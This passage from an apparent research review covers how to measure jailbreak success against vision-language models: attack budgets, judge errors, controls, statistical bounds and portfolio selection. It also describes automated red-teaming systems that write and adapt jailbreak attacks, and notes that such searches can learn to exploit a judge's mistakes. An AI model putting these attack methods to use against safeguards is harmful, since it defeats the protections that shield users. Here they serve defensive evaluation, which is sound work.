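When μ is above zero, even the most resistant behaviors have a minimum chance of breaking on each attempt, so the share of unbroken behaviors eventually falls much faster. A stronger OpenAI model followed the power law under attack, but Llama-3.2-3B did not.

Biroli argues that there is no fixed exponent. In an experiment with 400 requests and up to 10,000 attempts on each, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli attributes the exponential fall to the size of the test set. Any finite set has one hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that one and must become exponential. This is a good reason to be cautious about treating an exponential fall as a property of the model, but it does not rule out Halder and colleagues' explanation.

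The disagreement matters more for long extrapolations than for short ones. Feng and colleagues extrapolated tenfold, while Biroli extrapolated a hundredfold, from 100 attempts to 10,000. Over that larger range, the Beta model misjudged the share of behaviors left unbroken by a factor of 1.7 on one tested model and 1.9 on another, compared with about 1.2 for Biroli's five-number model. An error of 1.9 would turn a true unbroken share of 2% into nearly 4%. The ASR would barely change, but an estimate of the attempts needed to break every behavior could be far off.

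The forecasts also tend to be too low. Nine of the twelve predictions by Feng and colleagues were too low, and Hughes and colleagues report that their forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. A rising exponent would explain both results. Evaluators should therefore not treat a power-law extrapolation as a cautious upper estimate.

Only the results from Hughes and colleagues are directly relevant to images. Biroli's main experiments added noise to the internal vectors of small text models. It is safest to measure attack success up to the budget of interest. If that is impractical, the evaluator can test a small sample of behaviors up to the full budget and check the prediction against the results. None of these formulas covers an attack that revises its inputs after each failure, because the attack's chance of success changes between attempts.

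### Whether evaluators should limit the attacker

Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation should not artificially restrict the attacker's computation, because they want to know whether a defense works, and computer security normally assumes an attacker with ample resources. They accept that a defense can rely on attacks requiring infeasible computation, as encryption does. But if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break a defense in 24 hours, they do not regard the computation required as real protection.

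Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that real attackers have limited money and choose attacks that are worth the cost, so making an attack expensive could protect a system as effectively as making it fail more often. The black-box threat model in Wang and colleagues' *OpenRT* likewise assumes strict limits on the number and rate of queries. Some developers now report the effort an attack requires as a separate result. *SecPO* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, reports that successful attacks became rarer and took more effort.

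The appropriate budget depends on the claim being tested. A test with a small budget cannot support a claim that a defense is robust, especially for an open model that attackers can run privately without rate limits. An evaluator of a hosted service may be asking something narrower, such as how much harmful help a person can get before the provider intervenes. The provider's limits are part of that system, so ignoring them would make the test less realistic.

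Rate limits are weaker than they seem because attackers can use multiple accounts. At 100 image requests per account per day, 7,200 attempts on a single behavior would take one account 72 days, but 72 accounts could finish in a day. Most attackers would not need that many attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that, on the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the text requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts did so within the first 100.

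Another problem with relying on measured queries or compute is that they are only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because somebody may find a more efficient attack than those the evaluator tried. Beyer and colleagues achieved their hundredfold saving with existing attacks by dividing the budget differently. Measured ASR is similarly a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve.

These arguments support reporting a curve of success against budget instead of a single figure. Readers can then use the largest budget to judge the risk from determined attackers and the smallest to judge the risk from casual misuse. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator stopped too early, and the final ASR mainly reflects the stopping point. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested a text attack with 10 to 100 attempts per behavior and found that most gains came early but that stronger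 models needed much larger budgets.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. When Ehghaghi and colleagues computed GCG suffixes on a small model and used them on Qwen3-8B, success leveled off at 15% despite further computation on the small model. This was a limit of the transferred suffixes, and a direct attack on Qwen3-8B might have had a much higher success rate. A gradient attack on a defense that masks gradients would produce a flat curve for a similar reason. An evaluator who sees a flat curve should try a different attack before concluding that the system can withstand a larger budget.

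## Judging responses and the errors that accumulate

A larger attack budget produces more responses, and a judge has to decide whether each one is harmful help. Few teams can read tens of thousands of responses, so most automate the judging. Automated judges make mistakes, and even a small error rate can badly distort a worst-case figure, because a single positive verdict marks a behavior as broken.

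### Rules, classifiers and language models

The simplest judge is a keyword rule. It searches the response for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and counts every response without one as a success. The rule makes errors in both directions. It counts an answer that gives full instructions and then apologizes as a refusal. Guo and colleagues used this to bring FigStep's measured success rate close to zero without making any model safer. In another experiment, they gave text-only language models a caption of each image along with the request, and the measured success rate on Qwen2.5-14B rose from 11.1% to 79.9% on one set of VLGuard requests. At least part of that rise was false, because the model often refused in words that were not on the list.

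A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labeled examples. HarmBench's classifier takes the behavior and the response as input and predicts whether the response carries out the behavior. Llama Guard instead labels content as safe or unsafe according to a list of categories.

The third option is a general language model with written scoring instructions, and the scores depend heavily on those instructions. Wang and colleagues in *MMJailBench* and Cui and colleagues, whose attack updates its own strategy and attacker model, both use a scale from 1 to 5 and count 4 or more as a success. A 4 in *MMJailBench* means harmful help that someone could act on, while Cui and colleagues give a 4 to a response that contains prohibited content even if it does not directly fulfill the request.

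*OmniSafeBench-MM* scores each response separately for harm (out of 10), alignment with the request (out of 5) and detail (out of 5). A response is a breach if harm and alignment are both at least 3. The detail score then sorts breaches into borderline (1 or 2), partial success (3) and complete success (4 or 5), and the ASR counts only partial and complete successes.

Scoring harm and detail separately makes a low ASR easier to interpret. FigStep answers from GPT-5 averaged 3.70 for detail but only 1.76 for harm, so they were mostly specific but harmless. ImgJP answers from MiniGPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, averaging 3.76 for harm and 1.93 for detail. The benchmark's developers note that vague answers can come from leftover caution or from the model being unable to give specifics. Their rule counts both as failed attacks, so a model's ASR could rise simply because a new version gives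 more specific answers.

### How much judges disagree

*MMJ-Bench* scored the same responses with GPT-4 and with HarmBench's classifier. On Qwen-VL, FigStep's success rate was 85.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and 42% with the classifier. The table shows the average over all six models.

| Attack | GPT-4 | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HADES | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| FigStep | 51.7% | 25.1% |
| ImgJP | 46.1% | 42.1% |
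| Plain request with blank image | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| Visual-Adv, no perturbation limit | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| AttackVLM | 42.3% | 38.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 39.1% | 22.2% |

GPT-4 rates HADES and FigStep as the strongest attacks, but the classifier ranks them below every attack in the table that only optimizes the image. An evaluator who kept only the best attack for later tests would choose a different family of attacks depending on the judge.

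The benchmark's developers suggest that models often describe the harmful content of a picture without answering the request, and that GPT-4 counts the description as harmful. Their instructions to GPT-4 support this explanation because they included the answer but not the request, so GPT-4 could not check whether the answer fulfilled the request. Under FigStep, InstructBLIP only repeated the text in the image, yet GPT-4 scored the attack at 54%, while the classifier scored it at 14%. The classifier's question is closer to what a jailbreak evaluation should measure, but without human labels the accuracy of either judge is unknown.

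Guo and colleagues compared keyword rules with Llama Guard using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one judge marks 90% of responses as successes and the other marks 50%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of responses, and κ would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. Most of the κ values Guo and colleagues measured were close to zero or negative. κ can also be low when nearly all responses receive the same label, so raw agreement is worth reporting next to it.

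Cui and colleagues got a much more reassuring result in August 2026. They rescored GPT-4o's responses to their attack with a different language model, Seed 2.0, using the same rubric. The success rate was 82.02% with GPT-4o as the judge and 81.13% with Seed 2.0, and all seven attacks in the comparison ranked in the same order under both judges.

The two results are compatible. *MMJ-Bench* changed both the judge and the definition of success, while Cui and colleagues changed only the judge. Their test rules out the possibility that GPT-4o was scoring its own answers in some unusual way, but two models that follow the same rubric can make the same mistakes.

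Two judges can also produce similar averages while disagreeing about individual responses. VisCo, one of the seven attacks, scored exactly 54.23% with both judges, but its rate in each of the 13 harm categories differed by about two percentage points between them, with neither judge consistently higher. The judges must have disagreed about some responses, and although the differences canceled out in the average, they would not necessarily do so in a worst-case figure.

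### Errors that favor one system

Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognizes a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, the expected measured rate is:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that one judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on both systems and the judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge labels 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

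A judge's errors can depend on the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for harm, though such errors were rare on other models. Errors can also depend on the attack. Strings of random-looking characters may confuse a model into writing nonsense that some judges count as a success, which inflates the attack's measured success rate.

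If people label a sample of responses from each system under each attack, the evaluator can estimate both error rates and solve the equation for α:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. The correction becomes unstable when the two rates in the denominator are close together. It also applies only to the overall rate for one attack, but a worst-case figure needs correct verdicts on individual behaviors.

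### How false positives add up

Consider a perfectly safe model that refuses everything. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of the refusals, each attack has an expected ASR of f. With k attempts on each behavior and independent errors, the chance that the judge gets all k verdicts right is (1 − f)^k, so:

false worst-case ASR = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Error rate per response | 1 attempt | 11 attempts | 35 attempts | 100 attempts |
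|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 10.5% | 29.7% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 43.1% | 83.4% | 99.4% |

With a judge that is 99% accurate on refusals, the 35 attacks with results in *OpenRT* would thus together appear to break almost 30% of the behaviors on a model that never gave a harmful answer. Best-of-N with 7,200 attempts would appear to break nearly all of them even at an error rate of 0.1%. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by reading every answer their judge had marked as a success.

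The judge's errors are rarely independent. The false rate could stay at 1% however many attacks the evaluator runs if the judge always misreads the same few behaviors, but it reaches 35% after 35 attacks if no two errors fall on the same behavior. The actual rate is usually somewhere between the two, and the evaluator can find it only by checking the flagged responses.

Missed successes matter less for behaviors that several attacks can break. If a judge misses 20% of real successes and three attacks break a behavior, the chance of missing all three is 0.2³ = 0.8%, again assuming independence. False positives accumulate while false negatives partly disappear, so the worst-case figure tends to be too high. When W is the true worst case and the judge finds at least one success on every broken behavior, the expected result is:

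measured worst-case ASR = W + (1 − W) × [1 − (1 − f)^k]

With 35 attempts and a 1% false-positive rate, a true attack success rate of 60% appears as about 72%, and a true rate of 0% appears as about 30%. The errors inflate the rates of the safest systems most, which narrows the measured gap between good and bad systems.

Repeated attempts also magnify differences in the judge's error rate between systems. Suppose two models both refuse everything, but the judge mistakes 0.5% of one model's refusals and 2% of the other's for successful attacks. After 35 attempts, their measured worst-case rates are 16% and 51%.

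### Checking the successes

An inexpensive remedy is to pass every flagged response to a second judge and count it only if both agree. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals and their errors are independent, both do so on 0.01%, and the false worst-case rate after 35 attempts falls from 29.7% to 0.35%. If the second judge repeats one in five of the first judge's errors, the rate falls only to 6.8%. A different kind of judge is therefore a better choice than another model with the same instructions. Requiring agreement also misses some real successes. If two independent judges each recognize 90% of them, both will recognize only 81%.

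Human review is practical even with thousands of responses, because reviewers only need to read those flagged as successes. Testing a perfectly safe model on 200 behaviors with 35 attacks produces 7,000 responses. A judge with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 70 of them, which one person can read. A weaker model will produce many more flagged responses, but the reviewer can stop at the first confirmed success for each behavior. Reporting a separate success rate for each attack would require further review, since this shortcut leaves some verdicts unchecked.

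The reviewer should also read a random sample of responses marked as failures, including some from behaviors where no attack was marked as successful. If the reviewer reads only the marked successes, the review can only lower the reported attack success rate, and it won't show how many successes the judge missed.

In *MMJailBench*, GPT-5 judged the responses, and the attack success rate (ASR) based on its judgments differed from that of human experts by 0.3 percentage points. Agreement on individual harm scores was also high, with a weighted kappa of 0.97. This is good evidence for the benchmark's average rates but weaker evidence for any single model's rate. GPT-5 was also one of the 16 models tested and had the lowest ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work showing that language-model judges can favor their own output. The published results don't show that this happened here, but agreement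 figures for each tested model would settle whether it did.

### The blank-image control

Even a truly harmful response doesn't show that the attack worked, because the model might have answered the plain request anyway. Evaluators can check this by sending the unaltered request with a blank image. In *MMJ-Bench*, this control had a higher success rate than every attack on the larger MiniGPT-4. It succeeded on 74% of behaviors according to GPT-4 and 73.5% according to HarmBench's classifier, so the high rate is not due to one judge alone.

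A text-only control is also useful. On the same model, the request without any image succeeded 39% of the time according to GPT-4 and 25% according to the classifier. Adding a blank image raised these rates by 35 and 48.5 percentage points, respectively. Anyone who compared the optimized images only with text would have credited the optimization with that increase. The newer models in *MMJailBench* were much less sensitive to a blank image.

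The control needs as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, a text model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier study of the same model also allowed about 50 attempts. Its best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but repeating plain requests was clearly competitive with the jailbreaks.

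A behavior that the blank-image control elicits still belongs in the worst-case figure, because an attacker can also send plain requests. To measure what the attacks add, the evaluator can count the behaviors that at least one attack elicits and the control does not. This is better than subtracting one average success rate from another, because the control and the attack may succeed on different behaviors.

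### Refusing and failing to read

An image attack can also fail because the model failed to interpret the image. For example, the MiniGPT-4 models responded to FigStep by apologizing that they could not generate images, which a keyword rule would record as a refusal.

*MMJailBench* has the judge flag such cases separately and leaves them out of a conditional attack success rate:

conditional ASR = successes / (all responses − misunderstood responses)

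"Misunderstood" covers unreadable text, irrelevant answers and wrong interpretations of the request. Models misunderstood 4.14% of cases when the instruction was written in an image, compared with 0.37% for ordinary text. Excluding misunderstood cases raised the success rate for written images by less than two percentage points. The correction was small because these models read text in images well, but it could be large for models that read it less accurately. For example, if an attack succeeds on 20 of 200 behaviors and the model misunderstands another 100, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10%, while the conditional ASR, which excludes misunderstood cases, is 20%.

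The behaviors left in the conditional rate may be easier or harder than those removed. Each attack will leave a different set, so two conditional rates may describe different behaviors. The flag is also less reliable than the harm score. GPT-5 matched the human experts on 96.3% of the flag labels, but its macro-F1, which gives the rare label equal weight, was 0.85.

For a portfolio of attacks, it is simpler to record each response as a success, a refusal or a misunderstanding. A behavior that the model misunderstood under every attack is untested. Counting it as safe would make the system look safer than the evidence supports, and removing it would change the set of behaviors used to calculate the worst case.

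### What zero successes can show

Even with a perfect judge, a test covers only some of the requests an attacker could make. If an attack has a true success rate p over a large population of behaviors, the chance that it fails on all n sampled behaviors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero successes on 200 behaviors are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. This bound applies only to the attack tested, with its settings and budget. If FigStep fails 200 times, that puts no limit on MML's success rate. The bound also assumes that the judge recognizes every success. If it recognizes only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.9%.

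Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 prompts give an upper bound of 0.57% on the true rate of harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on the same test 59% of the time. Many existing test sets are still large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, which takes only 299 prompts. Comparing two models takes far more, about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

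These calculations treat prompts as independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of similar requests. If groups have m members on average and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 200 behaviors carry about as much information as 105 independent ones.

Running more attacks does not increase the sample size. Thirty-five attacks on 200 behaviors produce 7,000 responses, but the worst case has at most 200 independent results. Likewise, Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many queries it contains, because each query depends on the earlier ones.

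Reports can also confuse the share of prompts with the share of responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, in which four of 328 prompts were flagged, with five responses sampled for each. These figures give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts flagged, but readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

How much we learn from a failed attack also depends on whether it would have worked on a vulnerable system. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Evaluators can measure the success rate on unsafe systems with a positive control, a system already known to be vulnerable. If an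 attack fails on the control, its set-up is probably faulty, and its failures on other systems are weak evidence that they are safe.

None of this shows how a model would respond to requests unlike those in the test. A model could refuse every request in the benchmark and still comply with a kind that the benchmark does not contain. Kaur's bounds hold only for the distribution of requests that the evaluator sampled.

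### Choosing the strongest attack after the test

Strongest-attack ASR is also biased upward, because the evaluator picks the highest of several noisy results. Suppose 35 attacks all have a true success rate of 20%, and each runs on its own random sample of 100 behaviors. Their measured rates will have a standard deviation of four percentage points, and the highest will average about 29%. The evaluator would report that attack as the strongest and overstate its rate by about nine points. When the attacks share the same behaviors, their results tend to rise and fall together, so the bias is usually smaller.

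To avoid this bias, the evaluator can choose the attack on one set of behaviors and measure it on another. Prompts, image settings and attack strategies tuned on the test behaviors need the same split. Wei and colleagues used one for text attacks, with their second set of 317 requests. Developers who choose the best of many defense settings introduce the opposite bias, and their reported ASR will tend to be too low.

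If a portfolio of attacks is fixed in advance, its worst-case ASR on a random sample of behaviors is an unbiased estimate for the population, because the portfolio either breaks each behavior or doesn't, and the ASR is the average of those outcomes. If the evaluator keeps adding or adjusting attacks until the remaining test behaviors break, every confirmed success is still real, but the final percentage may be too high for new behaviors.

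### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must measure the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence), and each must measure it accurately (measurement validity).

Their main example of a failure of coherence comes from a study that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how the model picks its next token, and kept the best of the 392, while GCG got only one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the difference does not show that Generation Exploitation is the better method. It might be, but showing that would require giving both attacks the same number of tries.

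An evaluation can be invalid before any response is judged if its requests are not actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly prohibited requests, some of which asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be allowed for two. An earlier study had treated a high success rate in that category as evidence that the models were unsafe.

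A coherent comparison of worst-case figures requires the same behaviors, attacks, budgets, and rule for counting a success across systems. For the comparison to be valid, the behaviors tested must be harmful, and the evaluator must have checked the judge's errors on each system. If evaluators publish the individual responses, others can later apply a new judge or a stricter definition without rerunning the attacks.

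Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-team tests from these conditions if the tests are meant only to show that a failure is possible. One confirmed harmful response is enough to show that, and a developer can start fixing the weakness without knowing how common it is.

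## Choosing the attacks and writing the report

Success rates from different evaluations are comparable only if the evaluators made most of the decisions behind them before seeing results. The order of the attacks also matters, because running a compute-heavy attack on a behavior that a lighter attack has already broken wastes most of the compute it uses.

### The procedure

1. Write down the claim and the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues divide a threat model into what counts as success, which harmful requests the test set represents, and the conditions the attacker works under.
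2. Set limits on queries, computation and human hours. Keep part of each for adapting attacks and checking successes.
3. List candidate attacks, with at least one from each family the access allows, and add the plain request with and without a blank image. On a closed system, the gradient family usually shrinks to transferred images or attacks on a public vision encoder.
4. Adapt each candidate to the defense, using development behaviors that will not appear in the final test. Check that each attack works on a system known to be weak.
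5. Choose the portfolio from the development results, then freeze the attacks, their settings and their order.
6. Run the cheap attacks on every test behavior and confirm the successes.
7. Spend the rest of the budget on the behaviors that remain unbroken, and confirm those successes too.
8. Report everything, including the attacks that failed.

Step 1 requires an exact description of the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a jailbreak rate for one configuration would not apply to the other.

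Access to tools can also raise or lower an attack's success rate. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran multi-turn text attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with and without simulated tools. With the tools, ActorAttack's success rate rose from 51% to 56%, while X-Teaming's fell from 76% to 55.5%.

The evaluator should confirm successes before starting the more resource-intensive attacks, because a false positive does more damage in this procedure than usual. Besides counting an unbroken behavior as broken, it removes that behavior from the list for the stronger attacks, which might actually have broken it.

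### Added coverage per unit of cost

An attack is worth adding if it breaks behaviors that the rest of the portfolio does not. Its value at any point is:

value of attack a = (behaviors that a breaks and no chosen attack has broken) / (cost of running a)

Evaluators should measure each attack's resource use in whichever unit will run out first. The hypothetical example below has 100 behaviors and counts queries. A typographic attack needs one query per behavior, a compositional attack needs five, and a search-based attack needs 100. Plain requests don't elicit any of the behaviors, and the example doesn't count their queries.

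| Attack | Behaviors tried | Broken | Newly broken | Union | Queries | Queries per new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Compositional | 100 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 500 | 20 |
| Search-based | 55 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 5,500 | 550 |

The compositional attack breaks 35 behaviors, but the typographic attack had already broken ten of them, so the union rises from 20 to 45. The search then runs only on the 55 unbroken behaviors. This takes at most 5,500 queries, compared with 10,000 for the full set, and gives the same worst-case ASR of 55%.

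This saving makes the attacks harder to compare. The search broke 10 of the 55 hardest behaviors, or 18%, but nobody knows how it would have done on the other 45, so that 18% isn't comparable with the compositional attack's 35%. An evaluator who wants to rank the attacks has to run all of them on every behavior, or at least on a random sample.

Published success rates don't show how much coverage an attack would add, but Dou and Yang report the counts needed to work this out for one pair of text attacks. They ran X-Teaming on 200 behaviors, both in its original form and through AJAR, which lets an agent delete failed turns from the conversation before retrying. The original broke 130 behaviors and the AJAR version broke 152. The AJAR version failed on 25 that the original broke, so together they broke 177, or 88.5%. An evaluator who kept only the better version would have missed those 25.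 Some of them may be due to luck, since the attack varies from run to run, and a second run of the better version would show how many.

The same reasoning applies to the last 5,500 queries in the invented case, which could instead be used for 100 more typographic attempts or 20 more compositional ones on each unbroken behavior. Piloting the search on ten unbroken development behaviors would take 1,000 queries. If it broke two of them, the best estimate would be that it would break 11 of the remaining 55, but the 95% interval would run from about one to 30. A pilot this small can identify a useless attack or a very good one, but it can't distinguish between two with similar success rates.

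### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Greedy selection takes the attack with the highest value, recalculates the values of the others and repeats. If all attacks use the same amount of the budget and it allows k of them, the selected attacks break at least 63% as many behaviors as the best possible set of k attacks.

The guarantee follows from the fact that an attack never adds more to a large portfolio than to a smaller one inside it. Suppose the best set breaks B behaviors and the greedy portfolio has broken G so far. The k attacks in the best set would together add at least B − G, so at least one of them would add (B − G)/k or more. The greedy choice adds at least that much, which shrinks the shortfall to at most (1 − 1/k) of its previous size. After k steps:

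behaviors broken by greedy selection ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × B

For three attacks the factor is 70%. It falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows.

This guarantee no longer holds when attacks use different numbers of queries. Suppose the budget is 100 queries, one attack breaks one behavior with one query, and another breaks 90 behaviors with 100 queries. The first breaks more behaviors per query, so greedy selection takes it and has too few queries left for the second. A simple fix is to compare the greedy portfolio with the best single attack that fits the budget and keep whichever breaks more behaviors. This guarantees about 32% of the best possible result, and in practice it usually does much better.

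These guarantees assume that the evaluator already knows which behaviors each attack breaks and what each attack costs. They therefore apply to the development behaviors, where the evaluator has this information. They are also relative to the candidates on the list, so if every candidate is weak, the best portfolio will be weak too. With a dozen candidates, there is little reason to use greedy selection, because a computer can check all 4,096 combinations in moments. Greedy selection becomes useful when the list includes hundreds of variants.

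### Separate behaviors for selection and reporting

Choosing among many variants favors those that did well by chance, just as picking the strongest attack after a test does. The portfolio's coverage on the development behaviors therefore overestimates its coverage on new behaviors, and the final test needs behaviors that weren't used to choose the variants.

Separating training requests from test requests may not help if the two sets contain near-duplicates. Cui and colleagues, who developed the attack that updates its own strategy and attacker model, used 1,072 requests for training and removed any that repeated a test request or shared most of its words. But both sets came from the same 13 categories and were written the same way, so good results on the test set could still depend on familiar kinds of harm. The team also ran the trained attacker, without further training, on 500 requests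 from a different benchmark, SafeBench. It succeeded on 87.8% of them against GPT-4o, compared with 79.0% for IDEATOR. This result is better evidence that the attack had not simply adapted to one test set.

If the evaluator thinks of a new attack after seeing the final results, the report should list that attack's successes separately from the frozen portfolio's result.

### Systems that choose or write attacks

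A fixed portfolio is easy to repeat, but developers can learn what it contains and train against it. Several recent systems automate the choice of attacks, and some write new ones.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two language-model agents to test text models. One agent looks for jailbreaks in recent papers, writes code for the promising ones and revises any that succeed on less than 30% of a small validation set. The attack library began with four attacks and grew to 12. The other agent selects attacks for each request using a memory of their past success rates, resource use and results in combination. This is close to selecting attacks by the coverage they add, except that a language model makes the judgment.

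On 240 HarmBench requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for the strongest competitor, AutoDAN-Turbo. With only the four original attacks, which were written by people, AutoRedTeamer's success rate fell to 75%. It needed 82 queries for preparation, while AutoDAN-Turbo needed 60,000. AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4o, at 76% to 69%, even though the paper describes AutoRedTeamer as having the higher success rate on every model. The validation requests also came from HarmBench, so any overlap with the test requests would inflate the results.

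*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) goes further by having a coding agent rewrite the attack program itself, a file that generates jailbreak prompts for text models. In each cycle, the agent reads the previous results, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and edits the file. A fixed test program runs the new version and keeps the edit only if the score improves. Attack success makes up 60% of the score, and the rest rewards variety, novelty and coverage of different harm categories and target models.

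To see which edits mattered, the team ran the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles under three sets of rules. When the agent could change only numerical settings, its success rate in the later cycles averaged 46%. Letting it add new prompt templates as well raised the average to 64%, and unrestricted editing raised it to 79%.

The team then saved 200 successful prompts from a separate run and sent them to five models that the agent had not attacked during that run. On average, 40.0% succeeded, compared with 23.0% for the best existing prompt collection. Success rates ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model used in the search, to 3% on GPT-5.2. A second collection, developed against stronger models, reached 8.5% on GPT-5.2. In *OpenRT*, Wang and colleagues measured a 99% success rate on GPT-5.2 for EvoSynth, which searches against the target directly. The requests and judges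 differed, but a gap this large suggests that an adaptive attack loses much of its strength when the evaluator saves its prompts and stops adapting them.

AutoRISE also writes new requests within each harm category instead of using a fixed list of behaviors. Its success rates are shares of prompts, so an evaluator can't add them to a table of the behaviors each attack broke. The evaluator would first have to run the finished program on their own list.

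Of the three systems, only Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking (MAMJ), by Cui and colleagues, attacks through images. Its first stage rewrites the attacker's instructions, and its second trains the attacker's weights. Against GPT-4o, the untrained attacker succeeded on 35.4% of requests, rewritten instructions alone raised this to 68.7%, and both stages together reached 82.0%. The first stage produced over two thirds of the gain and, by the paper's accounting, used only about 12% of the computation for training, so most evaluators could reasonably stop after the first stage.

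During the first stage, MAMJ keeps an archive of instructions that work best on different requests. At the end, it selects the one with the highest average. That is sensible for building one strong attack, but an evaluator who wants the worst case should keep several from the archive and combine their results.

MAMJ does not make older attacks redundant. When AdaShield protected GPT-4o, MAMJ succeeded on 52.7% of requests and IDEATOR on 48.0%. But on the hate-speech requests, IDEATOR reached 58.9% and MAMJ 42.9%, so IDEATOR succeeded and MAMJ failed on at least 16% of those requests. MAMJ used the same trained attacker against every defense, and training it against AdaShield might have closed the gap.

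### Strength and reproducibility

Attacks on the stronger systems are harder to repeat. When Gautam and colleagues sent their saved prompts again, only about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. Overall success rates varied by less than two percentage points between runs, but different prompts succeeded each time. The worst case can therefore change even when the mean is reproducible, because it depends on which behaviors were broken.

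The outcome of the search can also vary. Cui and colleagues found that separate runs of the first stage could produce noticeably different instructions, so they ran it seven times and kept the best. AutoRedTeamer's memory makes its later choices depend on earlier results, so changing the order of the requests could change which attacks it selects.

| Approach | What changes | Reported preparation | What a repeat needs |
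|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed portfolio | Nothing after selection | Varies | Inputs, settings and judge |
| AutoRedTeamer | Choice of attacks and the library | 82 queries | Library, memory and order of requests |
| AutoRISE | Attack program | $116 and about 15 hours for two runs | Program and generator models |
| MAMJ | Instructions and attacker's weights | 48 GPUs for about 12 hours, plus the first stage | Instructions, weights and image generator |

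MAMJ's preparation makes sense only for large evaluations. Cui and colleagues calculate that MAMJ uses less total computation than IDEATOR after about 8,900 attacked requests. For a test of 200 behaviors on one system, the training alone would use about 15 times as much computation per behavior as running IDEATOR.

Automated systems also optimize against a judge, so they can learn to exploit its mistakes. Gautam and colleagues first used a published scoring guide, but human labels confirmed only 66.5% of the responses it marked as harmful. Many of the rest discussed a harmful subject without giving usable help. A revised guide raised the confirmed share to 91.3%. A search guided by the first version could have learned to produce false positives, which is a good reason to use a different judge for the final results.

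The best arrangement for most evaluators is a fixed portfolio of attacks alongside one automated attack system. The portfolio shows whether a new version of a model has improved against the same attacks, and the automated system finds what those attacks now miss. If the system succeeds on many behaviors where the fixed attacks fail, the portfolio needs replacing. The system's result is as repeatable as the model provider allows if evaluators freeze the system before the final test and save everything in the last column of the table.

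### The report table

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. A short table can prevent most of these problems. The example below adds more invented details to the invented case.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and access | Closed model with input and output guards, black-box access, one turn, no tools |
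| Success rate per family | Typographic 20/100, compositional 35/100, search-based 10/55 of those still unbroken |
| Worst-case ASR | 55% (95% interval 45% to 65%) |
| Curve against budget | 20% at 1 query per behavior, 45% at 6, 55% at 106 |
| Judge error | Reviewers confirmed 55 of 60 behaviors marked as broken and found 1 harmful answer in 100 sampled failures |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 12% with the guards, 3% without |
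| Attacks tried without success | Transferred gradient image: 0 of 50 development behaviors, but 30 of 50 on its surrogate |
| Untested cells | Full gradient attack (impossible without weights); multi-turn image attacks, audio and video (not run) |

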